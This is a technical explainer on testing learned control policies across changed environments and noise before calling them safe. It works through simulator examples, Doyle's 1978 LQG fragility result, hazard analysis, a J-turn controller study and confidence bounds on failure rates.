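# Testing control policies across environments and noise before claiming they are safe

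## What a perfect score in one simulator leaves open

A control policy is a rule that turns observations of a machine and its surroundings into actions, usually many times a second. In robots, vehicles and other physical systems, the rule is now often a neural network, which engineers train on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error, much of it in simulation. To test a policy, they run it and record whether it does its task. Robustness tests repeat those runs under changed conditions, such as a slippery floor, a shifted camera or a delayed signal, to find out how well the policy works outside the original test setting.

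### The control loop and the success rate

At any moment the machine and its surroundings are in some state, which includes positions, speeds, the weight of the load and the friction of the floor. Sensors measure part of that state, with some noise, and their output is the observation. The policy computes an action from the observation, for example a speed for each wheel. The action and the laws of physics then produce the next state, from which the sensors take the next observation. In symbols, at time step t:

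oₜ = h(sₜ) + noise,  aₜ = π(oₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the state, o the observation, a the action, h the sensors, π the policy and f the physics. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robotics, organises the whole field around this loop because a robot's actions change its environment and the observations it uses for later decisions.

A simulator is a program that takes the place of f and h. An episode is one run of the loop from a start state to success, failure or a time limit, and the success rate is the share of episodes that end in success. Suppose a company has trained a delivery robot for a warehouse, and the robot brings its box to the right station in all 1,000 simulated episodes, a success rate of 100%. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) says that most robot-learning papers report a success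 rate, often with little information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success.

### Performance, robustness and safety

Performance is how well the policy does its task under stated conditions. Robustness means performance stays within a stated limit across a stated set of changes. Safety means the risk of harm stays within stated limits. A policy can have any one of these properties without the others.

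In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) scored task failures and safety violations separately for the same simulated policies. One policy drove a simulated car toward a goal in SafetyCar, an environment with a budget for safety costs. In 10,000 unmodified episodes, it never failed the task but exceeded the safety budget 19.5% of the time. A second policy, trained with an added safety constraint, exceeded the budget in only 3.7% of episodes but failed the task in 10.1%. The extreme of this trade-off is what GS and colleagues call a "safe but useless" policy, which avoids every violation by ending the episode at once. A delivery robot that never leaves its dock is similar, and it is trivially robust because no change of floor or camera alters its result.

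Robustness also depends on the type of change being tested. The first SafetyCar policy still never failed its task with 10% noise added to its actions, but it failed the task in about 70% of episodes with 5% noise added to its observations.

A nominal test, meaning one in the unmodified environment, can also fail to distinguish a fragile policy from a robust one. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach goals behind two pillars whose size and current position it could not observe. Thirty policies learned from a reward that penalised collisions, and another 30 had an additional penalty for coming within 80 mm of a pillar's surface. Hao trained all 60 with pillars of 30 mm radius, and then widened the pillars.

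| Pillar radius | Safe success, collision penalty only | Safe success, with proximity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (as in training) | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 35 mm | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| 40 mm | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| 55 mm | 9.5% | 89.4% |

Safe success here means reaching the goal without touching a pillar. At the training radius, the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant. The later collapse was caused by small clearances, which the score does not measure. The first group passed the pillars with an average minimum clearance of 9.6 mm, and the second with 47.9 mm. The policies could not observe the radius, so they kept the same distance from a pillar's centre as it widened, and a few millimetres of growth used up the smaller margin. The larger margin is also fixed, so wide enough pillars would use it up too.

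### From "100% success" to "safe"

Concluding that the delivery robot is safe because it succeeded in all 1,000 episodes requires four inferences, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A robot can succeed in every test episode and still have a failure probability above zero. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 independent episodes will all succeed about 37% of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000), yet staff in a busy warehouse would notice that failure rate within days. Better evidence would come from running enough independent episodes and reporting a confidence bound, which is an upper limit on the failure probability, calculated from the results by a method that gives a correct limit with a stated frequency.

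Running more episodes under the same conditions doesn't show how a policy will perform under different ones. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a policy for two robot arms that folded a shirt in 13 of 20 runs from four fixed starting arrangements. After reorganising the laboratory, they ran it again from the same arrangements, and it failed all eight runs. If the success rate were still 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would be less than 1 in 4,000, so they suspected a change in the surroundings. They caught it only because they had matched the starting arrangements. To cover such cases, a tester has to deliberately vary the environment and the noise, and search for the combinations that make the policy fail.

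How well a simulator result carries over to a real machine depends on whether the simulator reproduces the physics that matter. In Hao's simulator the pillars have no solid body, so the arm can pass straight through one on its way to the goal. This choice was deliberate and kept training from breaking down, but a real pillar would stop the arm or fall over. Paired trials, which run the same policy under matched conditions in the simulator and on the real system, give direct evidence of whether the result carries over. However, the survey *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) points out that physical trials are evidence only for the conditions and amount of exposure they covered, and that success in single episodes does not establish that a robot can work unattended for long periods in the field.

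The remaining question is whether a policy that meets the scoring criterion could still cause harm. Because Hao's arm could reach its goal through a pillar, its plain success rate stayed near 100% even for policies that collided in 80% of episodes. If the delivery robot's simulator checks only whether the box has arrived, it will count a delivery as a success even if the robot clipped a worker's heel on the way. Human scoring has the same weakness when the criterion is loose. Three of the researchers working with Kress-Gazit watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down; two counted a failure and one a success. The test needs a written definition of failure that includes the harms in question, a separate count of safety violations, and a check that the scoring detects them.

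### Errors that accumulate

Test results are a weaker guide to untested conditions for a control policy than for an image classifier, because a policy's actions affect its later inputs. Engineers call a difference between the conditions in training or testing and those in deployment distribution shift. When a classifier mislabels one photograph in a fixed test set, the next photograph stays the same. But a delivery robot that turns slightly late ends up closer to a shelf, and its next camera image shows the shelf from an angle that may be rare in its training data, so its next action is likely to be worse. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives this as the standard account of compounding errors in policies that learn by imitation, in which small errors lead to states that the expert seldom visited and the policy makes further errors there.

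The effect makes scores on recorded data a poor guide to behaviour in the loop. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) uses a simple model to show the difference. A robot makes an error at each step with probability ε, and every error raises that probability by a fixed amount k until it reaches 1. If ε starts at 1% and k is 5 percentage points, the first error comes after 100 steps on average. The next 19 errors take only about 65 more steps, and after them the robot errs at every step. A test on recorded data would measure a 1% error rate throughout, because the record returns the robot to the expert's path after each step. The model is pessimistic in one respect. It leaves out recovery, although feedback often corrects an error before it grows.

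However, feedback does not always correct a policy's errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers systems in which disturbances die away exponentially fast, both when left alone and with the expert in control. It proves that even among these systems, there are tasks on which any smooth, deterministic imitator has an execution error exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than the error achievable on the expert's own data. The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system's expert stabilises that system but would destabilise the other, so a learner that copies the demonstrations well must destabilise one of them. Doing nothing would keep both stable but would imitate the expert poorly.

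This is a worst-case theorem about constructed tasks, and it does not mean that a given robot will fail. There are also known ways to reduce the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues found that policies did better on their hard example when they committed to several actions at a time or drew their actions from a more complex probability distribution. They also proved that sufficiently varied demonstrations limit the damage. Another remedy is DAgger, short for data aggregation, in which engineers run the learned policy, ask the expert for the correct action in the states it reached, add those answers to the training data and train again. A policy that learns by trial and error in a simulator has a similar advantage, because its experience includes the results of its own mistakes. But that experience covers only the simulator's friction, delay and sensor noise, and a change in any of these can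 lead the policy to states it has never visited.

### Doyle's result of 1978

Long before neural networks, control engineers found that a controller can succeed under nominal conditions without being robust. One example is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. The engineer models the next state as a linear function of the current state and the action, plus normally distributed noise. The cost to minimise is a weighted sum of the squared control effort and the squared deviations of the state from its target. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts of the optimal controller in discrete time. A state estimator, the Kalman filter, predicts the state from the model and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. A regulator then multiplies the estimate by fixed gains to obtain the action. If the model is right, no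 other controller has a lower average cost.

When the regulator can measure the full state and needs no estimator, the loop is guaranteed to stay stable even if the actuator's strength differs from the model by a factor of about two (6 decibels), or if the signal lags by up to 60 degrees of phase. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such guarantee holds once the estimator is in the loop.

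His counterexample has two state variables, one actuator and one sensor:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w,  dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w,  y = x₁ + v

The action is u and the measurement is y. The disturbance w has intensity σ and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so that a larger q puts more weight on accuracy relative to effort. The optimal regulator gain is then f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal estimator gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Now let the real actuator be m times as strong as the model assumes, with m = 1 for a perfect model. Doyle showed that the loop can be stable only if two expressions are positive:

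1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

With q and σ both at 60, each gain equals 10, and the system is stable only if m lies between 0.92 and 1.01, so an actuator just over 1% stronger than the model assumes makes it unstable. With q and σ at 9,600, the gains are 100 and the upper limit falls to 1.0001. Large enough values of q and σ make the tolerance arbitrarily small in both directions. Doyle added that engineers had often treated these same choices, a lower penalty on control effort and a larger assumed disturbance, as ways of improving a design.

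In a simulator with m = 1, this controller is stable and has the lowest possible average cost, and no number of nominal episodes would expose its weakness. Learning the controller by trial and error in the same simulator wouldn't help, because the optimum is unique and any method that reached it would arrive at the same margins. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) examined this danger in a discrete-time version and found that the loop is stable only for gains between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the nominal value.

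Doyle's result rules out a general guarantee, but individual LQG controllers can still be robust. He advised testing the margins of each design, which is still necessary. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compared LQG-optimal controllers with the hand-tuned one in use at the LIGO observatory, and every LQG-optimal controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both performance measures had poor phase margins.

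Control theorists later developed robust alternatives that give up some nominal performance to tolerate model error. But Lee and colleagues note that some systems lack robustness under any controller because of how their sensors and actuators relate to the dynamics. They also proved a lower bound on the cost of learning a controller from recorded data, which implies that any learning method needs a great deal of data on fragile examples of Doyle's type. For such systems, they suggest reconsidering the system's design, which may mean changing a sensor or actuator before any further training.

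## Stating the claim and what counts as failure

"The delivery robot is safe" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which results would contradict it. A testable claim has nine parts. The table gives an example of each for the warehouse robot, using invented figures.

| Part of the claim | Delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Release 3.2, with no changes to its network or settings during testing |
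| Task | Carry one box from the dock to the assigned station |
| Operational domain | Aisles at least 1.8 m wide; dry or damp concrete with a friction coefficient of 0.4 to 0.8; loads up to 40 kg; people walking at up to 2 m/s |
| Distribution of conditions | The proportions in the warehouse's records for the past year, such as damp floors in 8% of deliveries |
| Noise limits | Distance errors with a standard deviation of up to 3 cm; up to 150 ms from measurement to action |
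| Definition of failure | Any contact of the robot or its load with a person, shelf, vehicle or other object outside the docking points |
| Duration | One delivery, from leaving the dock to releasing the box, up to 10 minutes |
| Maximum failure probability | 1 in 1,000 deliveries |
| Confidence | 95% |

The claim is that release 3.2 has at most one collision per 1,000 deliveries in this domain and under these conditions, at 95% confidence. The robot's 1,000 simulated successes do not support that claim, even if the simulator is perfect. A policy with a collision rate exactly at the limit would still complete 1,000 deliveries without a collision 37% of the time, and 95% confidence allows at most 5%.

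The operational domain is the set of conditions that can occur, and the distribution is how often each one occurs. Both affect the result. Suppose the robot collides in 1 of 10,000 deliveries on dry floors and 1 of 100 on damp floors. If 8% of deliveries are on damp floors, the overall rate is 0.9 collisions per 1,000 deliveries, and the robot meets its target. If a wet winter raises that share to 12%, the rate rises to 1.3 per 1,000, and the robot misses its target.

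The limit has to come from a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and suggests accident statistics as one basis for an acceptance criterion. The robot's target doesn't account for severity, because a scraped shelf and a broken ankle count equally. A warehouse making 1,000 deliveries a day could also meet the target with a collision every day. The company would therefore need a much lower limit for contact with people, and a separate limit on undelivered boxes, say 2%, so that a robot parked at its dock doesn't pass.

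### From hazards to test factors

Hazard analysis gives a tester reasons to vary some environment factors and leave others alone. It starts with a harm and works back to the conditions that could bring it about. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats accidents as a problem of control, and allows for accidents in which every component worked as designed. The method has four steps, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises:

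1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under worst-case surroundings.
2. Draw the control loops, with their commands and feedback.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Work out the scenarios in which those actions could occur.

Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four types of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to give a command needed for safety, give an unsafe command, give a safe command too early or too late, or stop a safe command too soon or apply it for too long. The analysis could produce the following table for the delivery robot's brake.

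| Type | Unsafe control action | Factors to vary in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The policy does not brake when a person steps out from behind a shelf | Sight lines, lighting, colour of clothing |
| Unsafe | The policy brakes hard under a tall load, which topples | Load height and weight, friction |
| Too late | The policy brakes when the gap is already shorter than the stopping distance | Delay, speed, friction |
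| Stopped too soon | The policy releases the brake before the robot is at rest on a ramp | Slope, load, error in measured wheel speed |

Any of these can happen without a part of the robot breaking. ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm in road vehicles, and a companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 calls the weakness in the design a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. In its example, an automatic brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and stops the car on a highway. The brake's poor recognition is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition. The standard lists machine learning as an area where such weaknesses matter. A warehouse robot is outside its formal scope, but the concepts apply unchanged.

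Each triggering condition can become a test. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) turns conditions such as a blocked view, clutter or a narrow passage into simulated floor layouts and runs navigation software in them. When the software breaks a safety limit, the framework records the layout as a newly found unsafe scenario.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, applied hazard analysis to a learned policy for a simulated delivery drone. A neural network has no separate command for avoiding obstacles, so they split the flight into phases and looked for unsafe actions within those phases. They counted coming within 0.25 m of an obstacle as a hazard and chose wind as a test factor. In still air, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 episodes but came within 0.25 m of it. Its success rate was 95% in wind of 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40%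 at 18 m/s.

Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. Their results do not support this, because the drone violated the separation limit even without wind, and a 95% success rate means it failed once in every 20 attempts. They identified a factor that matters, but they gave no maximum failure probability or confidence level for their conclusion, and they counted a broken safety limit as a success.

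### Scoring the task and the safety limits together

Each episode needs two marks, one for completing the task and one for breaking a safety limit. As *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sets out, the two marks give four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. *SafeStage* (2026) writes the rates as formulas. If Sᵢ is 1 when episode i completes the task and Vᵢ is 1 when it breaks a safety limit, then over N episodes

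safe success rate = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ(1 − Vᵢ),  unsafe success rate = (1/N) Σ SᵢVᵢ

and the two add up to the ordinary success rate. Suppose a second look at the delivery robot's 1,000 successes finds contact with a shelf or a person in 12 of them. The success rate is still 100%, but the collision rate is 12 times the limit.

Counting only safety violations is just as misleading, because a policy that rarely moves rarely breaks a limit. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checked for this in vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Among the episodes that failed without a violation, it counted those in which the robot never touched anything. It found none in 70 of 81 combinations of policy and test suite, and the highest share was 7.2%, so inactivity explains little of those safety scores.

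The rate of unsafe successes also depends on the denominator. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), which tests simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings, reports the share of successful episodes that contain a collision. If a policy succeeds in 100 of 1,000 episodes and collides in 50 of those 100, unsafe successes make up 5% of all episodes but half of the successful ones. The collision detector needs testing too. In that paper's simulator, an agent can slide along a wall and keep moving, so a detector that infers collisions from blocked movement misses these contacts.

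### Keeping the acceptance criterion independent of the reward

Training adjusts a policy until it scores well on its reward. A test that uses the same score shows how well the training worked but does not detect whatever the reward leaves out. For example, Hao's collision penalty left out near misses, and only the separate measurement of clearance revealed them.

The acceptance criterion should therefore come from the hazards. It can overlap with the reward, since both may count collisions, but the tester should write it and, where possible, measure it separately. Senczyszyn and colleagues scored obstacle avoidance with a penalty based on distances measured by the drone's own laser sensor. If the sensor misses a thin branch, the penalty doesn't account for it. A safety test in a simulator can use the true distance instead.

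### The J-turn study

In a J-turn, a driver reverses at speed, spins the car through 180 degrees and drives forwards in the same direction of travel. Engineers study it as a last resort for avoiding a crash when braking would come too late. *ManeuverGPT* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025) used a group of language-model agents to write a schedule of throttle, brake and steering commands for the manoeuvre. The agents revised the schedule after seeing the result of running it in the driving simulator CARLA. A simulated sedan finished within 10 degrees of a full 180-degree turn in 90.11% of runs, and a sports coupe did so in 70.57%. The final angle was the only test of success. The 90.11% also doesn't measure any single version of the policy, because the agents kept revising the schedule between runs.

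Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a controller from the same approach, called G-Maneuver, under conditions that its development had not varied. Its training objective combined the final heading error, collisions and jerk, so it could not distinguish a car that had settled from one that was still sliding. Their acceptance test has two requirements:

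- **Completion:** the car turns 180 degrees, give or take 10, while the controller is active.
- **Recoverability:** during the last half second before the controller hands back control, the car rotates at no more than 20 degrees per second, and its direction of travel differs from its heading by no more than 15 degrees.

To choose the test factors, they considered four ways the manoeuvre can go wrong: turning too much or too little, loss of tyre grip, uncontrolled rotation and excessive roll. For each, they asked how it could happen, which measurement would reveal it, which control decision would cause it and which condition would make that decision more likely. Loss of grip, for example, shows up in the sideways acceleration. It happens when the controller's steering command requires more force than the tyres can supply. A slippery road makes that more likely, so they included weather as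 a factor.

The final grid had six factors and 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 combinations, each run once. The rates by reverse speed follow from the reported results for individual settings.

| Factor | Levels | Share of trials accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, cloudy, fog, rain | 20.1%, 20.1%, 4.9%, 22.6% |
| Wait between placing the car and starting | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s | None at 0.5 s; 17.0% to 27.1% at the others |
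| Reverse speed at which steering begins | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s | 15%, 48%, 4%, 1% |
| Angle at which counter-steering begins | 75, 90, 105 degrees | Effect depends on the reverse speed |
| Time of day | Day, night | 16.8%, 17.0% |
| Simulated driving after the manoeuvre | 0, 5, 10 s | 16.7% to 17.2% |

The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%), and 195 (16.9%) also met the recoverability requirement. It turned less than 170 degrees in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30, and more than 190 degrees in another 271. The last two factors in the table were controls that should not affect the manoeuvre, and they had almost no effect.

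### What the 16.9% measures

Chandra Shekar and colleagues compare the 16.9% with the reported 90.11% and attribute nearly all of the gap to the test conditions. But two of those conditions, the reverse speed and the counter-steering angle, are settings of the policy. Changing them makes a different policy, so the grid covered 12 versions of the schedule, including many that training would not have chosen.

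The percentage also gives every combination equal weight. A quarter of the trials started 0.5 seconds after the simulator placed the car in the scene, and none passed. Chandra Shekar and colleagues think the car was still settling on its suspension, which is more likely in a simulator than on a road. Fog trials make up another quarter of the grid, and all of them began with the car rolling at 0.49 m/s, so their low pass rate could come from the fog setting, the rolling start or both.

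A rough check using the reported rates shows that the headline result depends heavily on which combinations went into the grid. Among trials with the 10 m/s setting, 48% passed. Excluding trials with the 0.5-second wait raises that to 64%, and excluding fog as well raises it to between 77% and 86%. These figures are no better than the headline as estimates of performance on the road, because they depend on choosing the best speed after seeing the results. To estimate the failure probability in use, the study would have needed a fixed policy and conditions sampled in the proportions in which they occur.

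The 1,152 trials also cover only 192 distinct driving conditions, with six runs of each, because the two control factors made no difference. Lower friction in the rain had no clear effect, although grip was one of the main concerns. According to the documentation of Scenic, a tool for generating test scenes, CARLA's rain setting affects only the camera image. A tester who wants a wet road therefore has to set tyre friction separately and confirm that it changed.

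The study's map of failures is more reliable than its headline result, because a region where every trial fails does so however the tester weights it. Six of the 12 combinations of speed and angle had no accepted trial. The two settings also interact, since a later switch to counter-steering helped at 10 m/s but prevented completion at 6 m/s. Varying one setting at a time would have missed this interaction, which is a reason to use test designs that combine factors. The earlier score of 90.11% showed neither the failing combinations nor the interaction.

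### A score that picked the wrong setting

Chandra Shekar and colleagues compared the test software's built-in score with their acceptance test on the same trials. The built-in score counted a trial as a success if the car's total turn was within 25 degrees of 180 and the simulator raised no collision flag. The total included rotation after the controller had handed back control. By this measure, 156 trials succeeded, but only 80 of them passed the acceptance test. In 64 of the others, the car had not completed the turn while the controller was active, and in 12 it was still sliding or rotating at the end.

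The built-in score also rejected 115 trials that the acceptance test passed. It rejected 73 of these only because the simulator had raised a collision flag while resetting the scene, though the scene contained nothing to hit. The errors in both directions partly cancelled, so the totals, 156 and 195, look fairly similar.

The built-in score and the acceptance test ranked the settings very differently. Under the built-in score, 18 m/s with an angle of 105 degrees ranked first, at 54.2%, but no trial with that setting passed the acceptance test. The car had typically reached only about 158 degrees when the controller finished, and it coasted the rest of the way.

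These results are strong evidence that the definition of success matters, but weaker evidence for adding requirements that the training objective lacks. The built-in score was looser than the 10-degree limit used in development, and most of the disagreement came from when it measured the turn and from false collision flags. The new recoverability requirement removed only 20 of the 215 completed trials.

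### Finding the same pattern with fewer trials

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also tried to find the working settings without running the whole grid. Their adaptive search chose each new trial from the results so far, in four stages:

1. Test every combination of the lowest and highest levels, in each type of weather (128 trials).
2. Where two points on the same line give different results, test the point halfway between them, and repeat until the boundary lies between neighbouring levels (60 trials).
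3. Test points in the middle of the grid (32 trials).
4. Test all the neighbours of each accepted point until no untested neighbour remains (411 trials).

A replay of the search on the recorded results used 631 trials, 55% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 accepted trials. It identified the four best combinations of speed and angle and the complete failure at the 0.5-second wait. The 14 accepted trials it missed were all in two settings where success was rare and every trial it sampled had failed.

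A common coverage measure, the share of each factor's levels that the tests include, was 100% despite the missed trials. The policy passed 29% of the search's trials, compared with 16.9% of the full grid, because the search deliberately tested more points near successes. This kind of adaptive search is useful for mapping where a policy works, but its raw pass rate does not estimate how often the policy works.

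### Two runs on a real car

A failed J-turn can roll a car over, so Chandra Shekar and colleagues also used the simulation to choose where to test a real car. They ran two J-turns in an open parking lot with an instrumented Mini Cooper, at a reverse speed of about 6 m/s. The car turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within the 10-degree limit, and stayed stable. Two successes are little evidence, and the prediction was not demanding, since the best setting at 6 m/s passed in only 43.8% of simulated trials.

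Peak sideways acceleration averaged 17.0 m/s² over the accepted simulated trials, against 1.6 and 4.9 m/s² in the two real runs. The real car's lower speed explains part of that gap, but the simulated car rolled only about a tenth as far as the real one, and stronger sideways acceleration should make a car roll more. In the runs under G-Maneuver's development conditions, the simulated acceleration reached about 4.9 g, although tyres can supply only about 0.9 g on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.9. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

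The angle of the turn carried over from the simulator to the real car reasonably well, but the forces and roll did not. Two of the four failure modes behind the test grid, loss of grip and excessive roll, depend on those measurements. The study also reports higher sideways acceleration in rejected trials than in accepted ones (21.4 against 17.0 m/s²) as a sign that the rejected trials came closer to the car's physical limits. Because the simulator gets these forces wrong, that conclusion needs confirmation on a real car, as would any claim that the manoeuvre keeps the car from rolling over.

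## How many test episodes a claim needs

The claim for the delivery robot allows at most one collision per 1,000 deliveries, at 95% confidence. Suppose the contact records show no collisions in its 1,000 simulated deliveries. How much this supports the claim depends on the number of episodes, whether they were independent, and how the tester chose which results to report.

### Bounds from a perfect record

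If each episode fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n episodes succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound, the tester looks for the value of p at which a perfect record would have a chance of only δ, where δ is 5% for 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

Suppose a policy completes n independent test episodes without a failure. The tester rules out any failure rate p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small and ln(0.05) is about −3.

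| Maximum failure probability | Failure-free episodes needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For the delivery robot, 1,000 successes in 1,000 episodes support a failure probability of at most 0.3%, three times the 0.1% limit. The test is therefore too short to show that the robot meets the limit, even in its own simulator. The same results would support the limit at only 63% confidence.

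A robot's true collision rate also has to be far below the permitted rate for it to have a good chance of passing. A robot that collides in 1 of 2,000 deliveries, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 deliveries without a collision. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit. To say that this robot's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, the tester would need to assume how likely each failure rate was before the test. Kress-Gazit and colleagues take this Bayesian approach, treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. With that assumption, 1,000 successes again give a limit of about 0.3%.

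### Bounds when some episodes fail

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. If k of n episodes fail, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a chance of only δ:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of n. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the one for a perfect record.

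| Collisions | Upper bound from 1,000 deliveries | Deliveries needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.47% | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.63% | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 0.77% | about 7,750 |

Many papers use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, which is the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 10 episodes, *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, gives margins of about 30 percentage points at a 50% success rate and 19 points at 90%. At 90%, the interval therefore runs from 71% to 109%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 9 successes in 10 episodes is 55.5% to 99.7%.

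The normal approximation is inaccurate for failure rates near 0 and 1. The number of failures cannot fall below zero, so when a test produces few of them, their distribution is skewed and a symmetric interval fits it badly. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so with no failures the interval has zero width, even after a single episode. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands, Abuelsamen (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 1 and has nonzero width even when there are no failures. Its confidence level is approximate, whereas the Clopper–Pearson method guarantees at least the stated level for independent episodes.

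A bound can also be one-sided or two-sided. For 20 successes in 20 episodes, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is 86.1%. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is 83.2%, because the method splits the 5% chance of error between the two ends. A safety claim needs only the one-sided bound, since a success rate higher than stated doesn't undermine the claim. The report should name the type of bound, because the same results give different numbers.

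*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a bound that is tighter on average than Clopper–Pearson. It adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before calculating the limit. This makes good use of a small number of robot trials, but it suits a safety claim poorly. After any number of trials without a failure, one random draw in 20 gives a lower bound of 100% success, which would imply that the robot never fails.

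They also give bounds for continuous measurements, such as the smallest distance between the robot and a person. A standard version adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed share of episodes below a threshold, and the resulting bounds hold for every threshold at once. With 1,000 episodes, this adds 3.9 percentage points. If 2% of deliveries came within 10 cm of a person, the tester could claim that at most 5.9% do so. This bound is too loose to support a limit of 0.1%, but it describes how close the robot comes to people, which a count of collisions leaves out.

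### Repeated starts and dependent episodes

All of these bounds assume independent episodes. Many simulators are deterministic, so the same policy, start state and random numbers always give the same episode. Running that episode 1,000 times gives no more evidence than running it once. A tester can check for repeated episodes by comparing the recorded paths.

Repeats that share a start but have different sensor noise add some information, though usually less than new starts do. If n episodes consist of groups of m repeats, the effective sample size is

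n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are. It is 0 if the start makes no difference and 1 if the start determines the outcome. The formula holds because dependence within a group multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the delivery robot's 1,000 episodes came from 50 starts with 20 repeats each, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the test is equivalent to about 95 independent episodes, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 3.1%. More repeats would hardly help, because even an unlimited number from the same 50 starts would be equivalent to only 100 independent episodes.

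This calculation is approximate, and a tester can't estimate ρ from a perfect record because every outcome is the same. A cautious tester can instead treat each start as one observation. If 50 independent starts produce no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5.8% of starts lead to any collision in 20 repeats. The collision rate per delivery cannot be higher than that share.

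A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran their shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements. One policy succeeded in 18 of 25 runs, including all 15 from three of the arrangements, and mostly failed from a fourth. A rough calculation from these results puts the correlation between about 0.6 and 0.75, although five arrangements are too few to estimate it well. At that correlation, the 25 runs provide only as much evidence about starting arrangements in general as six to eight independent runs would.

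Dependence also arises when nobody resets the scene between tasks. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial work, each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left behind. *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or modelling the dependence within it. A delivery robot working through a shift has the same problem, because a badly placed box can obstruct its next ten deliveries. Conditions can also drift during a test. Vincent and colleagues give the example of lighting that changes as the sun sets, so later trials no longer come from the same distribution as earlier ones.

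### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Evaluation seeds determine the start states and noise in the test episodes. Training seeds determine the network's initial weights and the order of its training data, so each training seed produces a different policy.

A claim about release 3.2 of the delivery robot needs many evaluation seeds but only one trained network, the one the company will install. The evaluation seeds should be new, because the policy may have adapted to the starts used in training. A claim that a training method produces safe robots also needs many training seeds. If the company trains five networks and tests each in 200 episodes, it has 1,000 episodes but only five observations of the method. Their average can also hide one bad network among four good ones. Abuelsamen's proposed test protocol includes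 at least three training seeds when reporting training cost, and he notes that three give a range, not a confidence interval.

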